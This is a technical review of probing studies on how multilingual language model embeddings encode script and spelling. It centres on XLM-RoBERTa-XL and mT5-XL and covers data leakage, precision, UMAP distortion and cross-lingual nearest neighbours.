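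Leakage will differ between scripts and between the two classes. Latin, Cyrillic and Greek have capital letters, while Hangul, Thai and Chinese characters don't. Chinese, Japanese and Thai also don't normally put spaces between words, so their vocabularies should have fewer pairs that differ only in a leading space. A probe for a small script uses all of that script's tokens as positives, so every relative of a positive is in the dataset. The 600 negatives are drawn at random from about 250,000 tokens, so a given relative of a negative has about a 1 in 400 chance of being included.

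The remedy is to split the data by word family. A researcher can reduce each token to a common form, for example by removing the space marker and outer punctuation and lowercasing it, as Shravan does to identify variants, and then put all tokens with the same form in the same fold. This still leaves plurals and other inflected forms of the same word on both sides of the split. In their English experiments, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, also kept all tokens with the same lemma, or dictionary form, on one side. Lemmas are hard to define for a vocabulary that covers a hundred languages, so a multilingual study might instead group tokens that share most of their letters.

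Wen-Yi and Mimno don't mention grouping tokens by word family. If their folds were random, leakage may have raised the averages for both models by an unknown amount. Running the probes with both random and grouped splits would measure the effect. A control task with one made-up label per word family would show how much a probe can gain just by recognizing related words.

### What the accuracy means for a whole vocabulary

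Balanced accuracy doesn't measure how often the probe's positive labels are correct across the whole vocabulary. In the earlier example, the script has 1,250 tokens in a vocabulary of 250,000, the size Wen-Yi and Mimno give for both models. If the probe's 99.24% accuracy holds for both classes, it finds about 1,241 of the script's tokens but also wrongly accepts about 1,890 of the other 248,750. Most of the tokens it assigns to the script are therefore errors.

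The share of positive answers that are correct is the precision. If π is the script's share of the vocabulary and a is the accuracy in each class,

precision = πa / (πa + (1 − π)(1 − a))

| | Accuracy 99.24% | Accuracy 93.32% |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens correctly accepted | about 1,241 | about 1,167 |
| Tokens wrongly accepted | about 1,890 | about 16,600 |
| Precision | 40% | 7% |

The difference between the two models looks much larger this way. Both accuracies are above 90%, but only one in 15 of the tokens the second probe accepts is in the script.

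The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal error rates. The first probe's precision would be 100% if all its errors were missed positives, and 25% if they were all wrongly accepted negatives. Readers can't tell from accuracy alone how the errors are split between the classes, so a study should also report the error rate for each class.

A probe trained on balanced data can be adjusted for use on the whole vocabulary. Balanced training treats half of all tokens as being in the script, but the true odds are 1,250 to 248,750. Adding the logarithm of the true odds, about −5.3, to b corrects for this. The probe then accepts a token only if its original probability was above 99.5%, which gives far fewer false positives but more false negatives. The correction is exact only if the original probabilities are accurate, and they may be far too extreme if the training data are separable and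 the penalty is weak.

Balanced accuracy is still a reasonable measure of how embeddings are arranged, since it doesn't depend on how many tokens of each script a tokenizer includes. But a score of 99.24% doesn't imply that a probe could sort a whole vocabulary by script with hardly any mistakes.

### How certain is the score?

If the errors on n test tokens are independent, the standard error of an accuracy a is

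SE = √(a(1 − a) / n)

For 1,200 tokens and an accuracy of 99.24%, the standard error is 0.25 percentage points. The usual 95% interval, about two standard errors on each side, runs from 98.7% to 99.7%. But that accuracy corresponds to only nine errors, and the formula is rough for such small counts. The Wilson interval handles them better and runs from about 98.6% to 99.6%. At 93.32%, the standard error is 0.72 points and the usual interval runs from about 91.9% to 94.7%.

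A gap of almost six points between two models is therefore much too large to be sampling error in a category of this size. A paired test, which compares the two probes token by token, would detect smaller gaps more reliably. Small categories are a bigger problem, because a script with 20 tokens gives a balanced dataset of 40, in which a single error lowers accuracy by 2.5 points. If the overall average counts every category equally, this script affects it as much as Latin does.

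The ten folds share most of their training data, so they are not independent experiments, and dividing the standard deviation of their scores by √10 does not correctly estimate the uncertainty. Any two of the ten probes have 960 of their 1,080 training tokens in common. Each token helps to train nine probes, so an unusual token can push all nine in the same direction.

Suppose each fold score has variance σ² and any two scores have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then

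σ²/10 + (9/10)ρσ²

With ρ = 0.1, this is 0.19σ², nearly twice the value for independent folds. The problem can't be detected from the spread of the ten scores, because their sample variance is on average σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than σ² whenever ρ is positive. In this example, the usual calculation would give a standard error about 30% too small. Each fold also has only 120 test tokens, so at 99.24% accuracy a typical fold contains one error or none, and each error lowers the fold's score by 0.83 points.

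A researcher can get a more realistic margin of error by repeating the whole procedure with new negatives and new folds, then measuring how much the score varies. The positives are the same 600 tokens in every repeat, so this variation doesn't show how much the score depends on them. To estimate that, the researcher can resample the test results by word family, so that six forms of one word don't count as six independent pieces of evidence.

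## What did the probes find in XLM-RoBERTa and mT5?

Wen-Yi and Mimno presented their results in December 2023 at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. They trained probes on the token embeddings of XLM-RoBERTa-XL and mT5-XL, drew a two-dimensional map of each model's embeddings, and listed the nearest neighbours of individual tokens. The probes predicted script well from both models, though they made almost nine times as many errors on mT5. The models differed far more in which tokens were neighbours. In XLM-RoBERTa, most of a token's nearest neighbours share its script, while in mT5 they come from many scripts and are often translations.

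### Why these two models

Comparing two embedding matrices token by token requires vocabularies that share many strings in many scripts. Wen-Yi and Mimno compared the vocabularies of six models, after converting some tokenizers' space markers to the low bar so that strings would match. The average overlap was 60.4%, but much of it was Latin. XLM-RoBERTa and mT5 had the largest overlap outside the Latin script, at 59.4%. BLOOM, another multilingual model with about 250,000 tokens, concentrates on African and South Asian languages. Its vocabulary leaves out Slavic languages, Japanese and Korean, so it shares far fewer Cyrillic, Hangul and kana tokens with the other two.

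Wen-Yi and Mimno chose the XL version of each model because they thought larger models might have more expressive embeddings. The two XL models are close in size, with 3.5 billion parameters for XLM-RoBERTa and 3.7 billion for mT5.

### The accuracies

Averaged over categories, the probes were 99.24% accurate on XLM-RoBERTa-XL and 93.32% accurate on mT5-XL. Their error rates were 0.76% and 6.68%, so the mT5 probes made mistakes 8.8 times as often. On a balanced dataset of 1,200 tokens, that would be about 9 errors for XLM-RoBERTa-XL and 80 for mT5-XL.

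Wen-Yi and Mimno chart results for a selection of individual categories and give only the averages in the text. They describe XLM-RoBERTa-XL's accuracy as near perfect, and as significantly higher than mT5-XL's in most categories, so the gap doesn't come from just one or two scripts that mT5 handles badly. mT5's accuracy could still vary a lot between categories. If there were 20 categories, an average of 93.3% could mean that every probe scored about 93%, or that fifteen scored 98% and five scored 79%.

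Earlier work had suggested that the embedding layer reflects script. *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale* (2019) compared a translation model's representations of different languages and found that script had more influence on the embeddings than on the top layer of the encoder.

### The maps

The maps plot every token that the two vocabularies share, coloured by Unicode category. Wen-Yi and Mimno made them with UMAP, a method for arranging high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. *UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) describes the procedure. For each point i, the program finds a fixed number of nearest neighbours and gives each neighbour j a weight:

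v(j|i) = exp(−(d(i, j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here d is the distance between the points, ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, and σᵢ is a scale that the program sets separately for each point. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. The two weights for a pair, one from each point's side, are then combined into a single number vᵢⱼ. On the plane, each pair has a second weight uᵢⱼ, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the points move apart. The program shifts the points around to reduce the total mismatch:

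Σ [vᵢⱼ log(vᵢⱼ / uᵢⱼ) + (1 − vᵢⱼ) log((1 − vᵢⱼ) / (1 − uᵢⱼ))]

The first term pulls neighbours together, and the second pushes apart pairs that aren't neighbours.

On the map of XLM-RoBERTa-XL, tokens of different categories form isolated clusters. On the map of mT5-XL, the clusters are visible but overlap more. Numbers and symbols, however, are scattered in XLM-RoBERTa-XL and clustered in mT5-XL.

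The reversal counts against the simplest explanation of the gap, that mT5's embeddings are a noisier version of XLM-RoBERTa's, because extra noise should have scattered mT5's numbers as well. Numbers and symbols have no script, and they occur in texts of every language. XLM-RoBERTa may place a number near the words it tends to appear with, while mT5 may place it near other numbers. In one of the neighbour lists that Wen-Yi and Mimno print, the token "55" is among the nearest neighbours of "Nike" in XLM-RoBERTa-XL, which fits this idea but is only weak evidence because it is a single token.

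### What a flat map can distort

Reducing thousands of dimensions to two loses most of the geometry. McInnes and colleagues, who developed UMAP, acknowledge that the axes of its plots have no meaning, that it preserves short distances better than long ones, and that it can find structure in pure noise.

The size of a cluster is also unreliable, because σᵢ adapts to how crowded each neighbourhood is. In *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă (2026) generated two clusters of 500 points, one with ten times the standard deviation of the other, and UMAP drew them with similar sizes and densities. A compact cluster of Hangul tokens on a map therefore isn't evidence that their embeddings are compact.

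Biologists have argued most about such maps, since they routinely use them to sort cells by gene activity. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after the reduction to two dimensions. The typical overlap was at most about 14 of the 30. They also tested whether the maps correctly show how mixed two groups are, which is what a reader wants to know when comparing XLM-RoBERTa with mT5. In data on mouse embryos grown inside and outside the uterus, the map made well-mixed groups look more separate than they were. When the same data were scaled differently, the map showed the groups as well mixed even though some cells were completely unmixed in the original space.

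Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that this criticism goes too far. They agreed that maps distort distances and that fewer than 40% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map are its true nearest neighbours. But in all three of their datasets, they could classify more than 90% of cells correctly from their neighbours on the map. They concluded that maps are useful for forming hypotheses, which researchers should then check in the original high-dimensional data.

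The greater overlap on mT5's map is not just a product of flattening. The probes use the full vectors, and Wen-Yi and Mimno note on their poster that mT5 separates languages less well "even in high-dimensional space". The reversal for numbers and symbols has less support, since they describe it only from the maps. They could test it by counting how many of a number's nearest neighbours in the full space are also numbers.

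Repeating the maps would also help, since Wen-Yi and Mimno show one map per model and UMAP is partly random. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that clusters and outliers change from run to run on some datasets, while on others the map is extremely stable even though it reflects noise. Agreement between runs is therefore not enough to trust a map. As remedies, the paper explores taking the median of many maps and slightly perturbing the data before each run.

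### The nearest neighbours

Wen-Yi and Mimno took a random 1% of tokens, found each token's 50 nearest neighbours in the full embedding space, and counted how many Unicode categories those neighbours belong to. The average number of categories was 7.61 in mT5-XL and 1.64 in XLM-RoBERTa-XL.

An average of 1.64 means that at least 36% of the sampled tokens in XLM-RoBERTa-XL had all 50 neighbours in a single category, since every other token has a count of at least 2. The count does not show how the neighbours are divided among the categories. A token with 49 Latin neighbours and one Cyrillic neighbour has a count of 2, and so does a token with 25 of each.

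A high count also doesn't show that the neighbours share a meaning. If mT5's vectors were random, a token's neighbours would be a random sample of the vocabulary, and 50 random tokens would cover several categories as well. The evidence about meaning comes from lists of neighbours for five tokens, which Wen-Yi and Mimno had translated. This table shows some of the neighbours for two of them:

| Token | XLM-RoBERTa-XL | mT5-XL |
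|---|---|---|
| Nike | Adidas, Sony, BMW, Toyota, Mike, 55, Ferrari | Adidas, ナイキ ("Nike", Japanese), Reebok, 나이키 ("Nike", Korean), sneaker |
| アメリカ ("America", Japanese) | 米国 ("USA", Japanese), イギリス ("England", Japanese), 東京 ("Tokyo", Japanese), 미국 ("USA", Korean) | 미국 ("USA", Korean), Америка ("America", Macedonian), America, อเมริกา ("America", Thai) |

In XLM-RoBERTa-XL, the neighbours of "Nike" are companies of all kinds, along with a few first names and colours. In mT5-XL, they are almost all related to sportswear and include the brand's name in Japanese, Arabic and Korean.

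The neighbour lists for アメリカ ("America") show that the two models differ only in degree. Wen-Yi and Mimno's poster lists 17 neighbours from mT5-XL, in nine categories, and only two of the neighbours, the Japanese words for England and France, refer to another country. The 20 neighbours from XLM-RoBERTa-XL are mostly Japanese names for other places, but six mean America or the USA, in Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Persian. XLM-RoBERTa's embeddings therefore also place some translations near each other across scripts.

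Five tokens are a small sample, and Wen-Yi and Mimno chose them. They say that neighbours in mT5-XL are often direct translations, but they don't check the neighbours against a dictionary, so we can't tell how often. They have much stronger evidence for the difference in the number of categories than for the claim about translation.

Two Japanese scripts provide a more systematic test. Katakana is often used for words of foreign origin, such as アメリカ, and hiragana more for native Japanese words and grammatical endings. In mT5-XL, Wen-Yi and Mimno found that katakana tokens have more diverse neighbours, most often Latin ones, while hiragana tokens have more neighbours in hiragana and kanji. Latin tokens are very common, so some would turn up as neighbours by chance, but that applies equally to both scripts. Both scripts also occur in the same Japanese texts, so the language and the amount of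 training text can't easily explain the difference. The kinds of words written in each script can explain it, because a borrowed name usually has close equivalents in other languages, while a Japanese verb ending often has none.

Wen-Yi and Mimno also tested whether a token's frequency matters. They estimated how often mT5's tokens occur in a sample of mC4, its training text, divided the tokens into ten frequency bands and sampled from each. They found no correlation between a token's frequency and the number of categories among its 50 nearest neighbours. Training rarely updates the embedding of a rare token, so its neighbours could be close to random and come from many scripts. If that explained mT5's high average diversity, rare tokens should have had the most diverse neighbours, so the result is some evidence against this explanation. However, two effects could cancel out, with rare tokens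 having diverse neighbours because of noise and common tokens because of translation. Checking the neighbours in each band against a dictionary would test this.

The mT5 result surprised Wen-Yi and Mimno because the model isn't trained to translate. Through the 2010s, researchers had tried to place words from different languages in one shared space. Their methods usually needed paired texts, a starter dictionary or adversarial training, and tended to fail for very different languages such as English and Japanese. mT5 uses none of these and covers about a hundred languages at once.

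### How script can be separable while neighbours are translations

In mT5, a Japanese word lies right next to its Korean and Thai translations, yet a flat boundary can separate the scripts with 93% accuracy. A simple geometric model shows how both can be true.

Suppose there are two scripts, and every concept has one word in each. Let m be a vector of length 1 that stands for the concept's meaning. Let s be a vector of length 1 that stands for script and is at right angles to every meaning vector. The embeddings of the two words are

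e₁ = m + a·s and e₂ = m − a·s

where a is a positive number that sets how strongly the embeddings mark script. Finally, suppose that the meaning vectors of unrelated concepts are at right angles to each other.

Subtracting a word's embedding from its translation's cancels m and leaves a difference of length 2a. For two unrelated words in the same script, the script parts cancel instead. What remains is the difference between two meaning vectors at right angles, which has length √(1² + 1²), or 1.41. For unrelated words in different scripts, both parts remain:

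| Pair of words | Distance | a = 0.2 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations | 2a | 0.40 | 4.00 |
| Unrelated, same script | √2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Unrelated, different scripts | √(2 + 4a²) | 1.47 | 4.24 |

A word's nearest neighbour is its translation when a is 0.2, as in mT5, but every word in the same script is closer than the translation when a is 2, as in XLM-RoBERTa. The change happens at a = 0.71, where 2a equals √2. Cosine similarity gives the same threshold as distance because all the vectors in this model have the same length.

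A probe with weights w = s and b = 0 separates the scripts perfectly in both cases. Its score, w·e, equals a for every word in the first script and −a for every word in the second, so the sign is always right, however small a is. The distance between two embeddings combines their differences in all directions, so a small difference in script hardly affects it when the meanings are far apart. The probe's score depends only on the direction s, so differences in meaning at right angles to s don't affect it.

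Real vocabularies also contain related words, which can be closer to a word than its translation is. Suppose the meaning vectors of "Nike" and "Adidas" have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The distance between the two words is then 1, so "Nike" is closer to its Korean translation only if a is below 0.5. In both XL models, "Adidas" is the first neighbour listed for "Nike".

So far the probe never makes a mistake. To get errors, add random noise along the script direction, with a normal distribution and standard deviation σ. The scores for one script are now centred on a and those for the other on −a, and the boundary is still at 0. A token is misclassified when the noise carries it across the boundary, so the accuracy is

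accuracy = Φ(a/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Φ(2.43) is 0.9924 and Φ(1.50) is 0.9332. The two accuracies therefore correspond to script averages that lie about 2.4 standard deviations from the boundary in XLM-RoBERTa-XL and 1.5 in mT5-XL. A ratio of only 1.6 in relative distance is enough to produce nearly nine times as many errors, because few tokens lie far out in the tails of a normal distribution.

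The probe's accuracy depends on the size of *a* relative to the noise, σ, while the nearest neighbours depend on its size relative to the differences in meaning. With *a* = 0.2 and σ = 0.133, the probe is 93% accurate, and translations are about 0.44 apart, compared with 1.43 for unrelated words in the same script. With *a* = 2 and σ = 0.82, the probe is 99% accurate, but translations are about 4.2 apart and unrelated words in the same script about 1.8. Other values would give mT5's neighbours with XLM-RoBERTa's accuracy, so neither result implies the other.

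This is only an illustration. Wen-Yi and Mimno don't estimate a or σ, and their accuracies are averages over many categories that probably differ in both. The values 2.4 and 1.5 also assume normally distributed noise, two symmetric groups and a probe that has found the best direction.

### Evidence for separate directions

Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found something similar to this arrangement in a real embedding matrix. In *It's not Greek to mBERT*, they tested whether multilingual BERT's vectors split into two parts at right angles, one for language and one for the word's meaning. Multilingual BERT uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score tokens for output (weight tying), so their results apply to its token embeddings.

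A linear classifier was trained to predict the language of tokens from their embeddings, using sentences in 15 languages. The direction that the classifier used was then removed, and a new classifier was trained on what was left. This was repeated for 20 rounds. The removed directions together form a language subspace, and the remaining directions should carry little linear information about language.

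To test the split, Gonen and colleagues grouped the embeddings into as many clusters as there were languages and measured how well the clusters matched the languages, with 100% being a perfect match. The match was 35.5% for the original embeddings, 61.8% within the language subspace and 11.5% in the remaining directions. Language information is thus concentrated in a limited set of directions, though the clusters there still mix languages considerably.

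Their second test is very close to the geometric model. For each language, they averaged the embeddings of sampled tokens, assuming that differences in meaning would cancel out and leave the language part. They then subtracted the English average from an English word's embedding and added the average for another language. In the model above, this would turn m + a·s into m − a·s, which is the translation. Across 11 target languages, the correct translation was among the ten closest words 46.3% of the time, compared with 24.4% for the unchanged embedding. It was the closest word 10.5% of the time, compared with 3.6%.

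The improvement is large, but the method still misses more than half of the translations. When Gonen and colleagues instead had the whole model fill in a sentence of the form "The word 'SOURCE' in LANGUAGE is", the correct answer was among the top ten 70.3% of the time. They conclude that most of what the model stores about translation isn't linear. The unchanged embeddings already placed some translations close together, three years before the mT5 finding and also without paired texts.

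Comparable evidence for XLM-RoBERTa comes from its hidden states. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) found that 88 languages occupy similar subspaces once each language's average is subtracted. The averages differ along directions that stay fairly stable through the middle layers. Shifting a hidden state from one language's average to another's made the model predict tokens in the second language. Other directions, which carry information such as part of speech, were neutral between languages. These hidden states already include context, so the results support the general picture but don't show that XLM-RoBERTa's embedding matrix has the same structure.

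### Merging tokens with similar meanings

If tokens with similar meanings have similar embeddings, a model might manage with one shared vector for each group of similar tokens. To test this, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Tomato, Tomato, Tomate*, grouped a model's tokens by the cosine distance between their embeddings and replaced each embedding with its group's average. They then tested the altered models on five tasks, which covered 30 languages and included question answering and finding names in text.

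Multilingual BERT kept over 90% of its performance on the four classification tasks with a tenth of its vectors and no further pretraining. After some further pretraining, a twentieth was enough. Performance fell more on the fifth task, searching for relevant passages, but the model kept over 85% of it with a fifth of the vectors. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues shrank the vocabulary by deleting tokens instead of merging them. This worked about as well when 40% of the vocabulary remained, but performance fell sharply below that. Keeping many different tokens therefore matters more to the models' performance than giving each token its own vector.

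Zhang and colleagues found similar trends in the base and large versions of XLM-RoBERTa, which seems at odds with the finding that its tokens rarely have neighbours in other scripts. The conflict is reduced by two details of the method. Before merging tokens in those models, Zhang and colleagues used bilingual dictionaries to train the embeddings of translations to be closer together. Merged groups can also consist of related words in one language, such as "heavy" and "hard", rather than translations. The study shows that models can share vectors among similar tokens, but not that XLM-RoBERTa's original embeddings already placed translations together.

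*Parameter-Efficient Vocabulary Expansion via Cross-Lingual Embedding Alignment* (2026) adds vocabulary to models that generate text by deliberately making the embeddings of words with the same meaning partly align. It aligns both the input embeddings and the output embeddings, which are used to score possible next tokens. Zhang and colleagues had excluded such models because they must choose a specific token at each step, and a group of merged tokens doesn't determine whether to write "tomato" or "tomate".

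## How can an embedding reveal a script when the model never sees the characters?

The model receives only token numbers, so it can learn about a token's script only from the texts in which the token occurs. Korean text consists mostly of Hangul tokens, and Greek text mostly of Greek ones. As the model learns to predict tokens from their surroundings, the embeddings of all Hangul tokens come to have something in common, which a probe can detect. Wen-Yi and Mimno call their study descriptive and leave the cause open, so this explanation is an inference from how training works.

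### How script gets into a row

A row can change in two ways. When its token appears in the visible text, training adjusts the row so that the model gets better at predicting the hidden tokens nearby. In a model with weight tying, the row also changes when the model makes a prediction. At a hidden position, the layers produce a hidden state h, and the model gives token i the probability

pᵢ = exp(eᵢ·h) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ·h)

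leaving out some minor terms. One training step of size η then changes row i by

Δeᵢ = η(yᵢ − pᵢ)h

where yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The correct token's row moves towards h. Every other row moves away from h, in proportion to the probability that the model wrongly gave its token.

Suppose that the hidden states in Korean text have the form h = k + r, where k is the same in all Korean text and r varies from sentence to sentence. Some common part exists even before training, because nearly all Korean sentences contain the same few grammatical particles. Each time a Hangul token is the correct answer, its row moves a little along k, whatever the token means. Early in training, the model also gives Latin tokens some probability in Korean text, which moves their rows the other way. In the end, k·e is higher for Hangul tokens than for the rest, so a linear probe can separate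 them. The vector k corresponds to the script direction s in the earlier geometric model, while the average of r, which differs between tokens, supplies the meaning.

The twin tokens of Schäfer and colleagues, with their identical contexts, are an extreme case of the same process.

### What this predicts for unusual tokens

If surroundings are the source, a probe should do worst on tokens whose surroundings are mixed or that hardly ever occur.

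| Tokens | Where they occur | Prediction | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loanwords in the local script, such as アメリカ | Text in that script | Script stays readable | Not separately |
| Foreign names in their own script, such as "Nike" in Korean text | Text in many scripts | More errors than for ordinary Latin words | No |
| Commas and the digits 0 to 9 | Text in nearly every script | No pull towards any one script | For numbers, only on the maps |
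| Digits and marks of one script, such as ९ and the Arabic comma | Text in that script | Close to that script's letters, so probes for numbers and punctuation often miss them | No |
| Very rare tokens | Hardly anywhere | Accuracy near 50% | Not for script |

The diverse neighbours of katakana tokens in mT5 fit the first row but don't test it, because a token can have foreign neighbours and still lie on the right side of the boundary. The maps are also a weak test, because the explanation is consistent with numbers scattering, as they do in XLM-RoBERTa-XL, and with numbers clustering, as they do in mT5-XL. The Arabic comma would be a better test, since its category is punctuation but its surroundings are Arabic. Wen-Yi and Mimno report accuracy by category and not by token, so their results don't show whether the explanation is correct.

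mT5's lower score might come entirely from a minority of poorly trained rows for rare tokens, rather than from a weaker marking of script across the vocabulary. A row that training has barely changed stays near its random starting values, and a probe will misclassify about half of such rows. If a share q of the test tokens had such rows and the probe classified all the others correctly, the error rate would be q/2. The error rate is 0.76% for XLM-RoBERTa-XL and 6.68% for mT5-XL, so q could be at most 1.5% for the first and 13.4% for the second. Reporting accuracy separately for common and rare tokens would show whether rare tokens explain the difference.

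### Probing for single letters

In the closest earlier experiment, *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) tackled a harder problem, testing whether an embedding reveals which letters a token contains, such as whether "cool" contains an "o". They trained a separate probe for each letter, using a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) rather than a linear classifier. Each letter had its own balanced dataset, with about 80% of the tokens for training and 20% for testing, split by lemma in the English experiments. As a control, they trained the same probes on random vectors.

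The tests covered several English models, of which GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, did best. They also included GloVe, an older set of vectors computed from how often whole words occur near each other, for comparison. Multilingual BART, with 610 million parameters and a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, was tested on four scripts. The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct) with the share of true cases that the probe finds. Guessing gives about 50.

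| Embeddings | F1 | F1 with random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, English | 93.70 | 48.36 |
| GloVe, English | 67.57 | 49.57 |
| Multilingual BART, Latin | 80.95 | 39.13 |
| Multilingual BART, Cyrillic | 81.37 | 45.71 |
| Multilingual BART, Devanagari | 78.61 | 50.78 |
| Multilingual BART, Arabic | 76.37 | 51.88 |

The figure of 93.70 for GPT-J is probably too high. Kaushal and Mahowald describe it as an average over 26 letters, but they report just over 93 for the easiest letters (J, W, X, Q and Z) and between 83 and 86 for the hardest vowels, so the average can hardly be 93.70. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, conclude from Kaushal and Mahowald's chart that the published figures for three models, including GPT-J, are for the letter Z alone. When Sato and Sasano repeated the measurement for all letters, GPT-J's accuracy was 88.0%.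 It fell to 84.0% when they matched the lengths of tokens with and without a given letter. Long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe can gain a few points just by detecting length.

Kaushal and Mahowald could not group the multilingual tokens by lemma, so related words may have been in both the training and test sets, which could have inflated the scores. The gap between real and random vectors is still far too large to dismiss, so embeddings carry information about individual letters in at least four scripts.

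Kaushal and Mahowald first checked some simple explanations. Probes of GPT-J's embeddings identified 95.2% of first letters and 94.5% of second letters, and they still beat chance on the tenth letter of a token. The many alphabetical lists in web text might teach a model to group words by first letter, but that would not explain the accuracy on later letters. The probes also did slightly better, if anything, on less frequent tokens. This is evidence against the idea that the model memorized only the letters of common words, which sometimes appear spelled out, as in "t h e".

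### Where the letters come from

Kaushal and Mahowald propose two sources, the first of which is grammar. About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so recognizing adverbs helps a probe predict which words contain the letter. To test how much grammar explains, they gave the probe only grammatical features, such as a token's part of speech and whether it names a person. The F1 score was 52.34 with labels from a standard language tool and 61.24 with labels predicted from GPT-J's embeddings, against 49.68 for the control. The probe did best on letters with grammatical roles, including "s" and "y". The 61.24 may overstate the effect of grammar, because the predicted labels were probabilities computed from the embedding and could carry a little extra information. Either way, grammar explains only a small part of how embeddings reveal characters.

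The other source is variable tokenization. GPT-J's tokenizer has a single token for "dictionary" after a space, but without the space it splits the word into "d" and "ictionary". A misspelling or a plural produces different pieces. These versions occur in similar contexts, so a model can predict text better if it relates the whole-word token to the pieces, some of which are single letters. Kaushal and Mahowald estimated that a long word and its variants would have over 200 tokenizations in a large sample of web text and books.

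Kaushal and Mahowald tested this by training simple word vectors on 1.1 billion characters of text and randomly splitting some words in unusual ways. Vectors for whole words scored 60.55, and vectors for GPT-J's normal tokens scored 63.23. With 5% of words split at random, the score rose to 66.00, but with 50% it fell to 62.33, perhaps because each token then occurred too rarely in such a small corpus. The effect is modest, and they didn't test it in a large model.

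Sato and Sasano went further by training a small GPT-style model on altered text. In one version they replaced every vocabulary item with a fixed random string, so "she" became "wij" wherever it occurred. In another they picked a new replacement for each letter every time it appeared, so no word kept a stable spelling. They then probed for letters as before, once with subword tokens and once with whole-word tokens.

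| Training text | Subword tokens | Whole-word tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Fixed random string for each vocabulary item | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| New random letters every time | 58.2% | 50.0% |

Even when text consists of random letters and has no meaning, subword tokens still reveal something about the letters they contain. The tokenizer starts from single letters and merges neighbouring pieces in a fixed order of priority. If "b" and "c" merge before "c" and "d", the string "abcd" becomes "a" and "bcd". If "c" and "d" merge first, it becomes "ab" and "cd". Which token comes before "bcd" therefore depends partly on the letters inside "bcd", so a model that learns which tokens follow each other also learns something about their letters. In a setup with a specially designed tokenizer, Sato and Sasano destroyed these patterns by swapping tokens at random after tokenization,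 and accuracy fell from 62.4% to 50.1%.

Spelling conventions also provide information. English words rarely begin with "ck", so the start of a word limits which letters can follow. Sato and Sasano cut words into blocks of three letters, which removes the effect of merging. Accuracy was 80.3% for blocks inside a word and 50.1%, or chance level, for blocks at the start.

Another experiment confirmed the role of grammar more directly. Removing endings such as "-s" and "-ed" from the training text lowered the accuracy for whole words from 61.2% to 58.2%, and removing endings such as "-ly" as well lowered it to 57.3%. All of these experiments used English and small models.

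### Can a linear probe read spelling?

Hiraoka and Inui (2025) report in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* that a linear classifier could not extract letters from token embeddings at all. They give this as their reason for using MLP probes, in a footnote without numbers. They studied four models of about 7 billion parameters: LLaMA3, Gemma, Qwen2.5 and Amber. The tokens were lowercase, began a word and had at least five letters.

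When prompted with a few examples, LLaMA3 spelled 94.41% of these tokens entirely correctly and Amber 58.86%. All four models gave the correct first letter more than 94% of the time. The embeddings contained less spelling information. For LLaMA3, Gemma and Qwen2.5, the MLP probes predicted the first letter with over 80% accuracy but did worse with each later position. Amber, which has the smallest vocabulary, scored much lower even on the first letter.

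Hiraoka and Inui then probed the hidden states while the models were spelling. For the third letter of "token", for example, they used the hidden state after the model had written "t" and "o". The probes' accuracy was fairly good in the early layers of most models, dropped, and then jumped at what they call a breakthrough layer, a little under halfway through LLaMA3. In three of the four models, attention to the token being spelled was also highest at this layer. Disabling the 100 most influential neurons for a letter position in LLaMA3 affected spelling little for the first two letters and more for later ones.

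They conclude that models take the first letter from the embedding and reconstruct the rest in higher layers. The high scores in the last layers are weaker evidence than they look, because those layers are about to output the next letter and a probe there partly detects that output. This problem doesn't affect the low scores for the embeddings.

The footnote about linear classifiers conflicts with a more detailed result in *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J*, a LessWrong post by MW and JB. They trained linear probes on the same task as Kaushal and Mahowald and came close to the MLP scores. They also trained 26 linear probes for first letters, one for each letter. Choosing the letter whose probe direction was most similar to the token's embedding gave the right answer for about 98.7% of tokens, compared with 96.7% when GPT-J was prompted for the first letter.

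MW and JB computed their probes' F1 scores over all 46,893 purely alphabetic tokens, including those used for training, so memorization may have helped with rare letters. It is unlikely to explain the score for a common letter such as "s", which begins about a tenth of the tokens. There are 11 tokens for every dimension, and by Candès and Sur's result, random labels in the same proportion stop being linearly separable at about four tokens per dimension. The 2,132 tokens most similar to the "s" direction all begin with "s".

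Differences between the studies may explain part of the conflict. Hiraoka and Inui tested other models and left out short tokens, which Sato and Sasano found much easier (80.4% accuracy for up to three letters, 62.3% for seven or more). Still, a measured result should count for more than a footnote without numbers. First letters can be read linearly in at least one large model, but full spellings probably can't. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Itzhak and Levy in which the embeddings of RoBERTa and GPT-2 were enough to spell up to a third of the vocabulary, which also suggests that embeddings contain partial spelling information.

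### Why script is easier than spelling

If a model used whole words as tokens, someone could swap the spellings of all its Korean words among themselves, consistently in every text, and the tokenizer would still produce the same patterns of numbers. Training would therefore produce the same vectors. A probe for Hangul would score the same as before, because every Korean word would still be in Hangul. But a probe for one Korean letter would drop to chance, because the letters would no longer be connected to the words' meanings or uses.

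Sato and Sasano ran nearly this experiment for English using fixed random strings, and with whole-word tokens the accuracy for letters did fall to exactly 50.0%. A probe can identify a token's script just from which texts the token occurs in. But it can identify letters only through chance links between spelling and use, such as adverbs ending in "-ly", or through how the tokenizer splits words.

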